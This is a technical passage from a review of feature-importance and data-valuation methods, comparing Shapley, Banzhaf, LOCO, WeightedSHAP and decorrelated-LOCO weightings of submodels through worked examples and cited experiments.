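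A feature's gain can grow as the context gets larger. In the model Y = A × B × C, a feature gains 1 if both others are present and 0 otherwise, so it scores q² when each of the others is included independently with probability q. Each feature scores 1 under LOCO, 1/3 under the Shapley value, 1/15 under Beta(4,1) and 0 when scored alone. Favouring small contexts therefore risks missing features that matter only in combination.

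Linear models can behave the same way. Suppose Y = A − B, and A and B have variance 1 and correlation 0.9. A alone explains a variance of only 0.01, because B cancels most of its effect, but adding A after B explains another 0.19. The correlation here makes the gain grow with the context, contrary to Hu's general expectation. Whether the gain grows or shrinks depends on the sign of the correlation relative to the coefficients.

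### Noise in the submodels' values

So far we have assumed that the values v(S) are exact. In practice we estimate them, and the estimated gains may be more reliable at some context sizes than at others. Most of the evidence on this comes from data valuation, which scores training examples instead of features. There, the value of a set of examples is the accuracy of a model trained on it.

Kwon and Zou argue for giving small contexts more weight, because one more example hardly improves a model that already has hundreds, and noise easily hides such a small gain. To test this, they flipped the labels of 10 per cent of the training examples in 15 datasets and used each weighting to find the flipped ones. They measured success by the F1-score, which combines the share of flipped examples that were flagged with the share of flagged examples that were flipped, and has a maximum of 1.

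| Weighting | Average F1-score |
|---|---|
| First gain only | 0.442 |
| Beta(16,1) | 0.458 |
| Beta(4,1) | 0.451 |
| Shapley | 0.411 |
| Beta(1,4) | 0.259 |
| Beta(1,16) | 0.228 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.178 |

Beta(16,1) did best on average. Using only the smallest contexts did slightly worse, partly because models trained on so few examples often failed. The Shapley value was slightly better at a different task, deciding which examples to remove from the full dataset. This makes sense because removal starts from large contexts.

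Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, recommend the Banzhaf value instead. They studied neural networks, whose accuracy varies from one training run to the next even on the same data. They compared the rankings of 20 images from five runs. The average rank correlation between runs was about 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.856 for the Banzhaf value.

Their explanation is that errors do the most damage when a single submodel gets a lot of weight. They define a safety margin, the smallest total error in the submodels' values that can reverse the order of two clearly different players, and prove that equal weights maximize it. Compared with leave-one-out, their formulas give a margin with eight players that is 4.4 times as large for the Shapley value and 8 times as large for the Banzhaf value. The same ratios apply to the precision of score differences if the errors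 are independent and equally large. Submodels fitted to the same data usually have correlated errors, so the advantage may be smaller for features.

A stable ranking is not always the most useful one. Wang and Jia also used the values to find mislabelled examples. The Banzhaf value did best on 6 of 13 datasets, and the Shapley value and Beta(4,1) did best on 3 each.

*Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) also reports that Banzhaf values were less sensitive to noise than Shapley values. In the classifier it used, the k training examples nearest to a new case vote on its class. Adding noise examples left the Banzhaf values of the original examples unchanged but reduced the total of their Shapley values by over 25 per cent. This is probably because a distant example gets a vote only when the context contains few closer ones, and the Banzhaf value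 gives such small contexts very little weight.

These results transfer to features only in part. One training example among hundreds rarely matters, but leaving A out of the full model removes 0.76 of the 5 points of explained variance, even though B is still there. Large contexts can therefore be informative for features. Small submodels may well be easier to estimate, but better estimates would not remove B's credit, which is present even in exact values.

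### The difference between two scores

As noted earlier, size-only weights cannot give A its 4 and B its 0. In fact they leave the difference between the two scores unchanged, because such differences have a simple form. Take two features i and j, and let S be any set that contains neither. Feature i has the contexts S and "S with j", and feature j has the contexts S and "S with i". Write p_s again for the weight on a single context of size s. These contexts contribute

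to i: p_s [v(S with i) − v(S)] + p_(s+1) [v(S with both) − v(S with j)]

to j: p_s [v(S with j) − v(S)] + p_(s+1) [v(S with both) − v(S with i)]

When one subtracts the second line from the first, v(S) and v(S with both) cancel. Adding up over all S gives

score(i) − score(j) = Σ (p_s + p_(s+1)) × [v(S with i) − v(S with j)]

Each weight in this sum is the total weight on a pair of i's contexts, and each context belongs to exactly one pair, so the weights add up to one. The difference between the scores is therefore a weighted average of how much more i adds than j to the same set. Wang and Jia start their analysis of rankings from this formula.

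The only sets that contain neither A nor B are the empty set and C alone. Adding A to the empty set instead of B gives 4 − 3.24 = 0.76, and adding A to C instead of B gives 5 − 4.24 = 0.76. The difference between the two features' scores is a weighted average of these two values, so A scores exactly 0.76 more than B under every size-only weighting. Moving all the weight from the empty context to the largest one lowers both scores by the same amount, from 4 and 3.24 to 0.76 and 0. The difference stays the same if further features are added that are independent of A and B and have separate effects on Y. For a general correlation ρ it is 4(1 − ρ²), which is only about 0.08 at ρ = 0.99.

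Multiplying every LOCO score by the same number doesn't solve the problem either. A factor of 5.26 (1/0.19) gives A its score of 4 and leaves B at 0, but it also raises C from 1 to 5.26. Normalized LOCO avoids this by dividing each feature's score by a different number.

The weights do affect the comparison with C. A adds 3 more than C to the empty set, but 0.24 less than C to B. The ranking is A, C, B when the mean of q is between 0.69 and 0.93, A, B, C when it is lower, and C, A, B when it is higher. The middle range gives the same order as the squared coefficients, which are 4 for A, 1 for C and 0 for B. Beta(1,4) therefore ranks the features correctly, even though its scores of 1.41 for A, 1 for C and 0.65 for B are wrong. However, the range depends on the coefficients and correlations that the analyst wants to learn. At ρ = 0.99 it shrinks to between about 0.745 and 0.765.

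The formula also applies when an optimisation picks the size weights, as in *WeightedSHAP* (Kwon and Zou, 2022) for individual predictions. For any weights in this family, it implies that the scores of two features differ by at most the largest difference between what each adds to the same set. So two features that can replace each other in every submodel always get nearly equal scores, even if only one of them affects the outcome.

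## Learning the size weights from data: WeightedSHAP

An analyst often has no outside knowledge, such as the hospital's rate of missing results, to guide the choice of size weights. Naudot and colleagues describe choosing a weighting for a particular explanation task as an understudied problem. In *WeightedSHAP*, Kwon and Zou propose that the user define what good scores should achieve, then search for the size weights that come closest to achieving it.

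WeightedSHAP explains single predictions and uses conditional averaging. This means v(S) is the average prediction of the model f given the values of the features in S, minus the average prediction over the population. Kwon and Zou train a neural network, called a surrogate, to estimate these averages.

### How the search works

The method has four steps:

1. Estimate each feature's average gain at every context size, by adding the features in many random orders.
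2. Choose a set of candidate weightings. Kwon and Zou use 13, which include the feature-alone score, the Shapley value and leave-one-out (LOCO's counterpart for a single prediction). The others come from the Beta family.
3. Compute the scores under each candidate and rate them with the chosen utility.
4. Keep the candidate with the highest rating.

Estimating the gains takes almost all the time. On a dataset of fraudulent transactions, it took 20.7 seconds per prediction, and the search over weights took another 0.18 seconds. Since the Shapley weights are among the candidates, the result cannot do worse than the Shapley value on the chosen utility. Adding candidates cannot lower it either. However, *FW-Shapley* (2025), which presents a fast estimator for size-weighted values, advises against extremely skewed Beta weights.

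Kwon and Zou's utility rewards scores that put the features in a useful order. Rank the features by the absolute size of their scores and reveal them one at a time. After each step, measure how far the average prediction given the revealed features is from the actual prediction f(x). The sum of these errors is the area under the prediction recovery error curve, or AUP:

AUP = Σ | f(x) − E[ f(X) | values of the k top-ranked features ] |

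where k runs from 1 to d. A low AUP means that the first few features nearly recover the prediction. Only the order counts, so AUP has no bearing on whether one score should be twice as large as another.

In the three-feature example, let f be the true model 2A + C, and let A and B both equal 1. A alone recovers 2 points of the prediction, B alone recovers 1.8, and C recovers its own value. A's gain again depends only on whether B is in the context, so A's score is 2 − 1.8q and B's is 1.8(1 − q), where q is the mean inclusion probability of the weighting. The table shows the results for two inputs that differ only in C.

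| Weighting | Score of A | Score of B | Order and AUP at C = 1 | Order and AUP at C = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature alone | 2 | 1.8 | A, B, C: 2 | A, B, C: 1 |
| Shapley | 1.1 | 0.9 | A, C, B: 1 | A, B, C: 1 |
| Beta(1,4) | 0.56 | 0.36 | C, A, B: 2 | A, C, B: 0.5 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.2 | 0 | C, A, B: 2 | C, A, B: 2 |

At C = 1 the prediction is 3. When features are added in the Shapley order, the error is 1 after A and zero after A and C. At C = 0.5 the Shapley value ranks B above C, although B adds nothing once A is known. The Beta(1,4) weights rank C second, which halves the AUP. WeightedSHAP therefore uses the Shapley weights at C = 1 and the Beta(1,4) weights at C = 0.5, because each does better than every other candidate on that input.

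### Two correlated features

Kwon and Zou first examine linear models of two normally distributed features with variance 1. With two features, AUP is the error that remains after revealing the top-ranked one. Their model f = 1.5x1 + x2, with correlation 0.6 between the features, predicts −0.5 at x1 = 1 and x2 = −2. Given only the first feature, the expected prediction is 2.1, an error of 2.6. Given only the second, it is −3.8, an error of 3.3. The first feature is more informative by this measure, but the Shapley values are 2.7 and −3.2, so the second ranks first by absolute value.

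Kwon and Zou plot four cases, which combine two models with correlations of 0.2 and 0.6, and all four have a region of such inputs. Their formulas imply that this region contains 2.5 to 3.9 per cent of inputs when the correlation is 0.2 and 8.9 to 13.5 per cent when it is 0.6.

However, the result of this comparison follows from the definition of AUP. With two features, the error that remains after revealing the first is the second feature's absolute leave-one-out score. Ranking by absolute leave-one-out score therefore gives the lowest AUP for every model and every input. The plots show where the Shapley value disagrees with leave-one-out, and someone who doubts that leave-one-out is the right standard has no reason to count those cases as errors.

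### Signal and noise with a hundred features

The larger simulation has 100 features, and every pair has correlation 0.6. The first 20 affect the outcome, with coefficients from 1 down to 0.81, and the other 80 have no effect. Kwon and Zou fitted a linear model to 10,000 examples and explained its predictions for 100 new ones.

| Method | Average AUP | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.49 | 9.23 |
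| Shapley | 1.65 | 6.16 |
| WeightedSHAP | 0.77 | 7.90 |

Kwon and Zou interpret these numbers as a trade-off between signal and noise. Large contexts carry the most signal about the prediction, since a feature's gain there is small if other features already supply its information. With exact gains, leave-one-out recovered the predictions fastest, followed by the Shapley value and then the feature-alone score. But leave-one-out is the hardest to estimate, because it relies on a single context and drawing more random orders cannot reduce the surrogate's error there. The Shapley value averages over many contexts, so some of their errors cancel, but it also includes small contexts with less signal. A weighting between the two should keep much of the signal with less noise than leave-one-out.

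Kwon and Zou note that this is the opposite of their result for data valuation, where small contexts worked better. A weighting that works well for training examples is therefore not a safe default for features.

The error figures probably exaggerate how noisy leave-one-out is, because they divide the difference between the true and estimated gain by the larger of the two. For the 80 features without effect, the true leave-one-out gain is close to zero, so a tiny mistake counts as a large relative error. The Shapley values of these features are further from zero because they share credit with the features that matter.

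The trade-off also cannot fully explain why WeightedSHAP's AUP is about half that of the other two methods. Part of the improvement comes from choosing a candidate separately for each prediction. In the three-feature example, the Shapley weights have an average AUP of 1 over the two inputs, and no single candidate has a lower average. WeightedSHAP gets 0.75 by switching between candidates. Kwon and Zou do not report how well the best single candidate did in their simulation, so the fall to 0.77 could come mostly from better weights or mostly from switching.

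### Tests on real data

Kwon and Zou also explained gradient-boosted tree models on four regression and four classification datasets. They tripled the number of features by adding columns that mix the existing features with noise. Like B, these added columns have no effect of their own but may correlate with useful features. Kwon and Zou could have used them to test directly how often each method ranks a useless column above a useful one, but they report only how well the top-ranked features recover predictions and outcomes.

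WeightedSHAP recovered the predictions better than the Shapley value and MCI, a score that uses a feature's largest gain in any context. The improvement over the Shapley value was almost guaranteed, because the method minimises AUP on the same inputs used for the test, and both steps use partial predictions from the same surrogate.

The comparisons with actual outcomes are more informative. On the airfoil dataset, the top ten features ranked by WeightedSHAP gave a mean squared error of 0.53, lower than the Shapley order gave with any number of features. On the fraud dataset, its top 14 features gave an AUC of 0.995, higher than the Shapley order ever gave. AUC is the probability that a model rates a random positive case above a random negative one. With linear models and on other classification datasets, WeightedSHAP did about as well as the Shapley value or better.

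These measures are still closely related to AUP. If f predicts the outcome well, an order that quickly brings the partial predictions close to f(x) will usually bring them close to the outcome too. Some of this closeness may be coincidence, because with several orders to choose from, a few features can happen to give the right prediction for one input.

Kwon and Zou repeated the search for two other measures, each time with a utility that matched the measure. One measure fills in the missing features with their averages. The other, exclusion, removes the top-ranked features first, and an order scores better if the prediction gets worse quickly. WeightedSHAP did better in most settings, but its weights were chosen separately for each measure. None of the experiments tests weights chosen for one purpose on a clearly different one.

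Kwon and Zou acknowledge that there is no agreed metric for feature attribution and that no method does best on both inclusion and exclusion. The three-feature example illustrates this. At C = 1, removing the features in the Shapley order gives errors of 0.2, 1.2 and 3, which total 4.4, while the order from every other candidate totals 5.2. AUP selects the Shapley weights for this input, whereas exclusion would select any of the other candidates.

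Finally, Kwon and Zou compared the two methods on images of handwritten digits. WeightedSHAP highlighted the final stroke that distinguishes a nine from a zero, while the Shapley value missed it. But they picked images on which the two methods' AUPs differed a lot, for instance 2.52 against 7.45, so the images are not typical.

### New weights for every input

The general definition of WeightedSHAP allows one set of weights for a whole dataset, but the algorithm in the appendix evaluates the candidates at a single input x and keeps the best one for that input. Two patients can therefore get explanations with different weights.

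This makes scores hard to compare between patients. In the table above, A scores 1.1 for the first input and 0.56 for the second, although the model is the same and the inputs differ only in C. Any fixed size weights would give A the same score for both inputs. The scores for the first input add up to its prediction of 3, but those for the second add up to only 1.42, not its prediction of 2.5. Averaging such scores over many patients to get a global ranking would mix different measures.

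Like other weights computed from the submodels, WeightedSHAP's weights violate linearity. Raising C from 0.5 to 1 adds 0.5 to the value of each submodel that contains C. A contributes nothing to this addition, so under linearity its score would not change, but under WeightedSHAP it does. Kwon and Zou's statement that a semivalue keeps all the Shapley axioms except efficiency therefore does not extend to WeightedSHAP.

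Choosing the weights once for the whole population would restore comparability. The utility could be the inclusion AUC, which *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) computes by adding up the values of the submodels as the features enter in ranked order. In the three-feature example, with explained variance as the value, the Shapley order A, B, C gives 4 + 4 + 5 = 13, leave-one-out gives 11, and Beta(1,4) gives 14, the maximum. The search would then choose Beta(1,4) or a similar weighting and rank C above B. The scores would still be distorted, because the utility depends only on the order of the features.

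### Evidence from data valuation

Wang and Jia give a different reason to abandon the Shapley weights. They argue for the Banzhaf value because its equal weights keep a ranking stable when the submodels' values are noisy. Kwon and Zou's experiments do not test this argument on features, because their candidates do not include the Banzhaf value.

For features, how much more stable Banzhaf values are than Shapley values depends on how many submodels one can evaluate. With ten features and independent, equally large errors in all 1,024 submodels, the difference between two Banzhaf values is 2.7 times as precise as the difference between two Shapley values. With 100 features, one can evaluate only a small sample of the submodels. If one draws 1,000 contexts at random for a feature, the submodels' errors make its Shapley value only about 10 per cent less precise than its Banzhaf value, because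 few contexts other than the empty and the full one are drawn more than once. Using a surrogate further weakens the stability argument for Banzhaf values, because one network supplies all the submodels' values and probably makes similar errors on similar submodels.

Recent work on data valuation puts more emphasis on the value function. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) concludes from earlier studies that the value of a training example always depends on both the value function and the weights. In *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) examine the common practice of keeping the highest-scoring training examples, which sometimes works no better than choosing at random. They attribute this partly to summing individual scores, which ignores overlap between examples, so high-scoring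 near-duplicates all get selected.

The same thing happens with features. In the three-feature example, the two features with the highest Shapley values are A and B, which together explain 4. A and C would explain 5, B and C would explain 4.24, and a random pair explains 4.41 on average. Ranking by Shapley value therefore gives the worst pair. The Banzhaf value and Beta(2,2) give the same pair, while Beta(1,4) and LOCO give A and C. The choice of weights can therefore affect selection. Instead of changing the weights, Tian and colleagues compute separate scores for each validation example and combine them so that further help with the same example counts for less.

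Li and colleagues attribute the problem to linearity. They prove that changing the submodels' values can change the best inclusion order while leaving every Shapley value the same. Other fixed size weights have the same problem because they are also linear. In their experiments, rules that give up both linearity and efficiency showed potential to rank players better than rules that give up only efficiency. WeightedSHAP also gives up both when it picks new weights for every input, so its lower AUP is not evidence that any fixed set of size weights would beat Shapley's.

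## Weighting submodels by accuracy and independence

WeightedSHAP chooses its weights from data, but for any one prediction they still depend only on the size of the context. B and C therefore get the same weight as contexts for A, although A contributes 0.76 when added after B and 4 when added after C. C can get more weight only if the weights depend on which features the context contains.

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, remarked in brackets that it was an intriguing idea to "weight the submodels according to their predictive value", but did not develop it there. Their 2023 preprint turns the idea into a formula that also favours contexts nearly independent of the feature, to bring the score closer to decorrelated LOCO.

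### Four cases of correlation distortion

Verdinelli and Wasserman illustrate correlation distortion with a linear model of d features that have variance 1:

Y = βX₁ + γX₂ + … + γX_d + noise

They look at the importance of X₁ when only X₁ has an effect (γ = 0) and when only the other features do (β = 0). They consider each case first with independent features and then with features that are exact copies of each other.

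| Case | Effects | Features | LOCO | Shapley | Decorrelated LOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | only X₁ | independent | β² | β² | β² |
| 2 | only X₁ | exact copies | 0 | β²/d | β² |
| 3 | all but X₁ | independent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | all but X₁ | exact copies | 0 | γ²(d − 1)²/d | 0 |

With independent features, adding X₁ to any submodel gains β², so any weights that sum to one give X₁ a score of β², which is 0 in Case 3. With exact copies, no feature adds anything once another is in the model, so LOCO is 0. For the Shapley value, the symmetry axiom gives the d identical features equal scores, and the efficiency axiom makes those scores add up to the value of the full model, so each feature gets that value divided by d. The full model's value is β² in Case 2. In Case 4, the other d − 1 features together contribute γ(d − 1) times a single variable, so the value is γ²(d − 1)².

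The preprint gives the Shapley value in Case 4 as γ²d², which can't be right because it is more than the full model explains. With ten features and γ = 1, the full model explains 81 and X₁ gets 8.1, but the printed formula gives 100. The preprint's general formula for this kind of model, which counts d features besides X₁, reduces to γ²d²/(d + 1). This agrees with the table above if d is redefined to include X₁, so the printed entry is probably missing a divisor.

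Cases 1 and 2 have the same equation for Y and differ only in the correlation, yet the Shapley value of X₁ falls from β² to β²/d. From Case 3 to Case 4, the Shapley value of X₁ rises from 0, although X₁ still has no effect. Correlation can therefore make the Shapley value too high or too low. In the three-feature example, B's score is too high, as in Case 4, and A's is too low, as in Case 2, but both less severely.

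The cases with exact copies also show the limits of any correction. If β = γ(d − 1), Cases 2 and 4 produce data with the same distribution, since Y is β times one variable plus noise in both. Any score computed from that distribution, including the Shapley value, must therefore be the same in both cases. Decorrelated LOCO is β² in one and 0 in the other, so no amount of data could reveal which is correct. Verdinelli and Wasserman accept this. They would rather conclude that a duplicated feature's importance can't be estimated than report a small number that makes it look unimportant, though they call the choice a matter of opinion.

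### Decorrelated LOCO and its costs

Write W for the feature whose importance one wants, Z for all the other features, and μ(w, z) for the regression function. Decorrelated LOCO leaves μ unchanged and imagines a population in which W and Z keep their own distributions but are independent of each other. It is the LOCO score of W in that population:

dLOCO(W) = E*[ (μ(W, Z) − μ₀(Z))² ] / Var(W)

The star means that W and Z are drawn independently, and μ₀(z) is the average of μ(w, z) over the distribution of W. Dividing by the variance of W makes the score equal to the squared coefficient in a linear model. The 2021 definition omits this division, but the scores in the three-feature example are the same either way because every variance is 1. For A, the regression function is 2A + C and μ₀ is C, so the difference is 2A, whose mean square is 4. For B, the two functions are identical, so the score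 is 0.

Estimating this from data means pairing each observed value of W with the other features of every other observation. As with marginal averaging, correlation makes many of these pairs unrealistic. With a correlation of 0.9, the values of A and B differ by more than 1.5 in fewer than one observation in a thousand, but in 29 per cent of the artificial pairs. A linear regression may extrapolate well to such pairs, but a random forest has no similar observations to base its predictions on. Verdinelli and Wasserman simulated a case where one of the other features is 3W² plus noise and Y is 5W plus noise. Their estimate of decorrelated LOCO was much too small.

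Decorrelated LOCO also has a larger bias from errors in the estimated regression function. If that error has size e, the bias is of order e for decorrelated LOCO, but of order e² for LOCO and the Shapley value. If e is 0.05 and there are 10,000 observations, sampling error is around 0.01, so a bias around 0.0025 hardly matters, but a bias around 0.05 puts the confidence interval in the wrong place. The standard correction for such a bias would require estimating the densities in the ratio p(w)p(z)/p(w, z), where p stands for probability density. This ratio is least reliable when the correlation is strong, which is when one most needs the correction.

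In 2021, Verdinelli and Wasserman tested the correction on four nonlinear or interacting models, running 100 simulations per model with 10,000 observations each. They counted how often the confidence interval contained the true decorrelated value. With random forests, it did so in 75, 0, 21 and 5 per cent of the simulations. With additive models, which sum a smooth function of each feature, it did so in 79, 88, 20 and 83 per cent. Coverage rose to 97, 92, 98 and 85 per cent when they combined additive models with a restricted form of the regression function, in which W entered linearly or through a polynomial, with interactions. The restriction has to be roughly correct, however, and it failed completely on one of the four models when combined with linear regressions.

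A weighted average over refitted submodels needs no artificial pairs, because every submodel uses only combinations of features that occur in the data. This is a reason to look for weights that bring the average close to decorrelated LOCO.

### Contexts that give the decorrelated score

The marginal contribution of W to a context S equals decorrelated LOCO, apart from the division by the variance, under two conditions:

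- **Accuracy.** W and S together determine the regression function, so the features outside them can be left out at no cost.
- **Independence.** W is independent of S.

Verdinelli and Wasserman call this easy to see and leave out the proof, which takes three steps. First, by the accuracy condition, the submodel on W and S predicts as well as the full model, and its prediction is a function m(W, S) that equals μ. Second, the submodel on S alone predicts the average of m over the values that W takes when S is known. By the independence condition, knowing S says nothing about W, so this is the average over the whole distribution of W, which is μ₀. Third, the gain of W is the mean squared difference between the two predictions:

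gain = E[ (m(W, S) − μ₀(S))² ]

Since W and S are independent, averaging over real observations is the same as averaging over independently drawn pairs. The gain is therefore the numerator of decorrelated LOCO.

For A, the context C meets both conditions, and A's gain there is indeed 4. No context meets both for B, because an accurate one has to contain A, which is correlated with B. But B needs only an accurate context, because it has no effect. An accurate context determines the regression function without such a feature, so the feature's gain is 0 however strongly it correlates with the context. This is why B's gain after A and C is 0.

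Weighting submodels by independence alone isn't enough. The 2021 paper tested a simple remedy that discards every feature whose correlation with W exceeds 0.5, then computes LOCO from the rest. This puts all the weight on one context. In the three-feature example, that context is C for both A and B, so A gets its 4 but B gets 3.24, twice its Shapley value. The remedy's results in simulations were also disappointing.

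### The formula and its divisions by zero

Few real datasets contain a context that meets both conditions exactly. Verdinelli and Wasserman therefore average over all contexts with weights proportional to accuracy divided by dependence. Their specific choice is

weight of S ∝ 1 / ( L(S) × ρ(W, S) )

L(S), the loss from the omitted features, is the value of the full model minus the value of the submodel on W and S. The dependence ρ(W, S) is the canonical correlation between W and S. When W is a single feature, this is the correlation between W and its best linear prediction from S. Other measures would fit the same scheme.

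The formula as written always divides by zero. The largest context omits nothing, so its loss is 0, and the empty context contains nothing for W to correlate with. The preprint gives no rule for these contexts. A simple fix is to add a small constant, or floor, to each factor. With both floors at 0.1, the weights in the three-feature example are as follows.

| Feature | Context | Gain | Loss | Correlation | Share of weight |
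|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | empty | 4 | 1 | 0 | 7.6% |
| A | B | 0.76 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8% |
| A | C | 4 | 0 | 0 | 83.3% |
| A | B and C | 0.76 | 0 | 0.9 | 8.3% |
| B | empty | 3.24 | 1.76 | 0 | 19.3% |
| B | A | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 3.3% |
| B | C | 3.24 | 0.76 | 0 | 41.7% |
| B | A and C | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 35.8% |

A scores 3.71, much closer to 4 than its Shapley value of 2.38. B scores 1.97, which is further from 0 than its Shapley value of 1.62. C scores 1, as always.

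A does well because one context is both accurate and independent, and it gets most of the weight. For B, the context C gets a high weight for its independence although it is inaccurate, and the context of A and C gets a high weight for its accuracy although it is correlated with B. The size of the floors decides between them:

| Accuracy floor | Dependence floor | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.71 | 1.97 |
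| 0.01 | 0.1 | 3.71 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 3.96 | 2.03 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 3.96 | 0.05 |

Lowering the accuracy floor to 0.01 multiplies the weight of the accurate context for B by ten, and B's score falls to 0.50. A's score doesn't change. The loss in A's contexts depends only on whether they contain C, and A's gain depends only on whether they contain B, so the accuracy factor doesn't affect the balance between high and low gains. Lowering the dependence floor instead brings A's score closer to 4 but raises B's to 3.03, nearly all that B explains alone.

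Both scores come close to their targets when the dependence floor is small and the accuracy floor is much smaller. In effect, only the accurate contexts then count, and the most independent of them count most. The difference between A and B grows to 3.9, from 0.76 under every size-only weighting.

The accuracy floor also depends on the outcome's units, because it is measured in those units squared. Recording the outcome in millimetres instead of centimetres makes every loss 100 times as large, which has the same effect on the weights as cutting the floor from 0.1 to 0.001. B's score would drop from 39 per cent of the explained variance to about 1 per cent, with no change in the data. Expressing each loss as a share of the explained variance would avoid this.

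### Two correlated features that both matter

The three-feature example favours the method because the only feature correlated with A has no effect, so a context can leave it out and still be accurate. Suppose instead that Y = A + B + noise, where A and B again have correlation 0.9. Decorrelated LOCO is 1 for each feature. A alone explains 3.61, because it also captures part of B's effect, and A adds only 0.19 after B. Neither context gives A a score of 1, since the empty context is inaccurate and B is strongly correlated with A.

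A weighted average of 3.61 and 0.19 equals 1 only if the empty context gets about 24 per cent of the weight, and nothing in the formula ensures that it does. With a dependence floor of 0.1, each feature scores 2.84 at an accuracy floor of 0.1, 1.33 at 0.01 and 0.36 at 0.001. The Shapley value is 1.9. The very small accuracy floor that worked well for B moves the score towards LOCO here, because the only fully accurate context is the largest one. An analyst who didn't already know the answer couldn't tell which floor to use.

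This is a serious weakness, since correlated features that each have an effect are common. In a linear model, normalized LOCO gives both features their correct value of 1 without any averaging. To be useful, the weights would have to improve on normalized LOCO in nonlinear models, where it can still be distorted.

### The two simulations

Verdinelli and Wasserman tested the formula on two models at several correlations. The first is the linear model of the four cases, and the second is Y = 5X² + noise, with the same correlation between every pair of features. For both models, the modified Shapley value is closer to decorrelated LOCO than ordinary LOCO is at every correlation plotted.

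They present this as a proof of concept, and it shows very little about the weights. The plots don't include the ordinary Shapley value, so they can't show an improvement over it. In the nonlinear model, the result holds for any weights. If the features are normal with variance 1, the gain of X is 50(1 − R⁴), where R is the correlation between X and its best linear prediction from the context. The gain equals the decorrelated value, 50, in the empty context and shrinks as the context grows. LOCO is the smallest gain, so any average of the gains is at least as close to 50 as LOCO is. The same reasoning applies to the linear model if only X₁ has an effect, but the preprint doesn't give the coefficients.

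The accuracy factor has no effect in the nonlinear model either. X determines the regression function by itself, so every submodel that contains X has a loss of 0. Only the dependence factor can give one context more weight than another.

With ten features and a correlation of 0.9, LOCO is 10.5 and the Shapley value is 15.9. The formula with a dependence floor of 0.1 gives 12.5. It does worse than the Shapley value because, like the Banzhaf value, it doesn't correct for the large number of middle-sized contexts. The empty context gets about ten times the weight of any other, but there are 511 others, so the empty context gets only 2 per cent of the total weight. The Shapley weights give it 10 per cent.

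One way to correct for this is to multiply each context's Shapley weight by accuracy divided by dependence. In the same model, this gives 32.4, a clear improvement on the Shapley value. Verdinelli and Wasserman may have done something similar, because they sampled submodels "as with the usual Shapley values", but their printed formula contains no such factor. The correction doesn't solve the problem with B. In the three-feature example, with both floors at 0.1, it gives A 3.51 and B 1.68.

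### Which axioms survive

The modified value violates efficiency. With both floors at 0.1, the scores of A, B and C add up to 6.68 instead of 5. With the accuracy floor lowered to 0.01, they add up to 5.21.

It also violates linearity, as WeightedSHAP does. Raising C's coefficient from 1 to 3 doesn't change any of B's gains. But with both floors at 0.1, B's score falls from 1.97 to 1.80, because contexts without C become less accurate and lose weight.

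The reweighted scores still satisfy the dummy axiom, because a feature whose gains are all zero has an average gain of zero under any weights. They can violate symmetry, which requires equal scores for two features that have the same gain in every context. The weights also depend on correlations, so two such features can get different scores if one correlates more strongly with a third feature.

The formula doesn't satisfy Verdinelli and Wasserman's new axioms either. Their first axiom requires a score of 0 for B, but the formula's score for B only approaches 0 as the accuracy floor shrinks.

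### Other ways to deal with the correlation

Later papers cite the 2024 article mostly for its criticism. Il Idrissi and colleagues cite it when they say that interpreting Shapley values as importance measures is disputed. Du and colleagues, who include Wasserman, compare LOCO, normalized LOCO, decorrelated LOCO and Shapley values with their own method, but leave out the modified Shapley value.

An alternative is to weight the observations instead of the submodels. The 2021 paper outlines a method, borrowed from causal inference, that gives more weight to observations with unusual combinations of features until W and Z are no longer correlated. One then computes LOCO from the weighted data. In the three-feature example, the few observations where A and B differ greatly would need very large weights, so this method also suffers from the lack of data in such regions. Verdinelli and Wasserman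 do not test it.

Another approach is to score correlated features together. Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest starting with one feature, adding the others in order of their correlation with the group, and tracking the group's LOCO. If the group starts with A, LOCO rises from 0.76 to 4 when B joins, which shows that B was masking A's importance. But LOCO also rises to 4, from 0, if the group starts with B.

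*iLOCO* (2025) condenses this comparison into one number for each pair of features, the sum of their separate LOCO scores minus their joint score. A strongly negative number is supposed to mean that both features are important but correlated. The number is 0.76 + 0 − 4 = −3.24 for A and B, and 0 for the other two pairs. It correctly identifies the pair that shares information, but it would be wrong to conclude that B is important in its own right.

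Du and colleagues remove the correlation before they compute any scores. Their method, disentangled feature importance, has three steps:

1. Transform the features into independent latent features that stay as close as possible to the original ones.
2. Compute the LOCO score of each latent feature. There is no correlation left to distort it.
3. Pass each latent score back to the original features, in proportion to the square of how strongly each one varies with that latent feature.

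In the three-feature example, A is 0.85 times its own latent feature plus 0.53 times B's, and B is 0.85 times its own plus 0.53 times A's. A's latent feature scores 2.87 and B's scores 1.13, and the squares of the two multipliers are about 0.72 and 0.28. A therefore gets 0.72 × 2.87 + 0.28 × 1.13, or 2.38, and B gets 1.62. These are exactly the Shapley values, and in this example the two methods agree at every correlation between A and B. The new method computes them without refitting any submodels, but it doesn't remove B's credit.

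Du and colleagues intend this, because their score is meant for interpretation and should credit every feature that carries a signal. They describe their method as free of correlation distortion in this sense, but by the standard of the four cases, B's 1.62 would clearly be distortion.

The scores also depend on the choice of latent features, as Du and colleagues acknowledge. In one of their examples, two features are exact copies and a single latent feature represents both. If A has a coefficient of 2 and its copy has a coefficient of 0, each would score 4, so the scores would add up to twice the variance the pair explains. The formula for normally distributed features gives each a score of 2.

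## Counting only some submodels: the strongest, the least and the most favourable

Verdinelli and Wasserman's formula brought B's score close to 0 only when inaccurate contexts had almost no weight. Several methods go further and give most submodels no weight. They keep only the most accurate submodels, the context where a feature adds least or most, or the smallest sets of features that guarantee a prediction.

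### The strongest submodels

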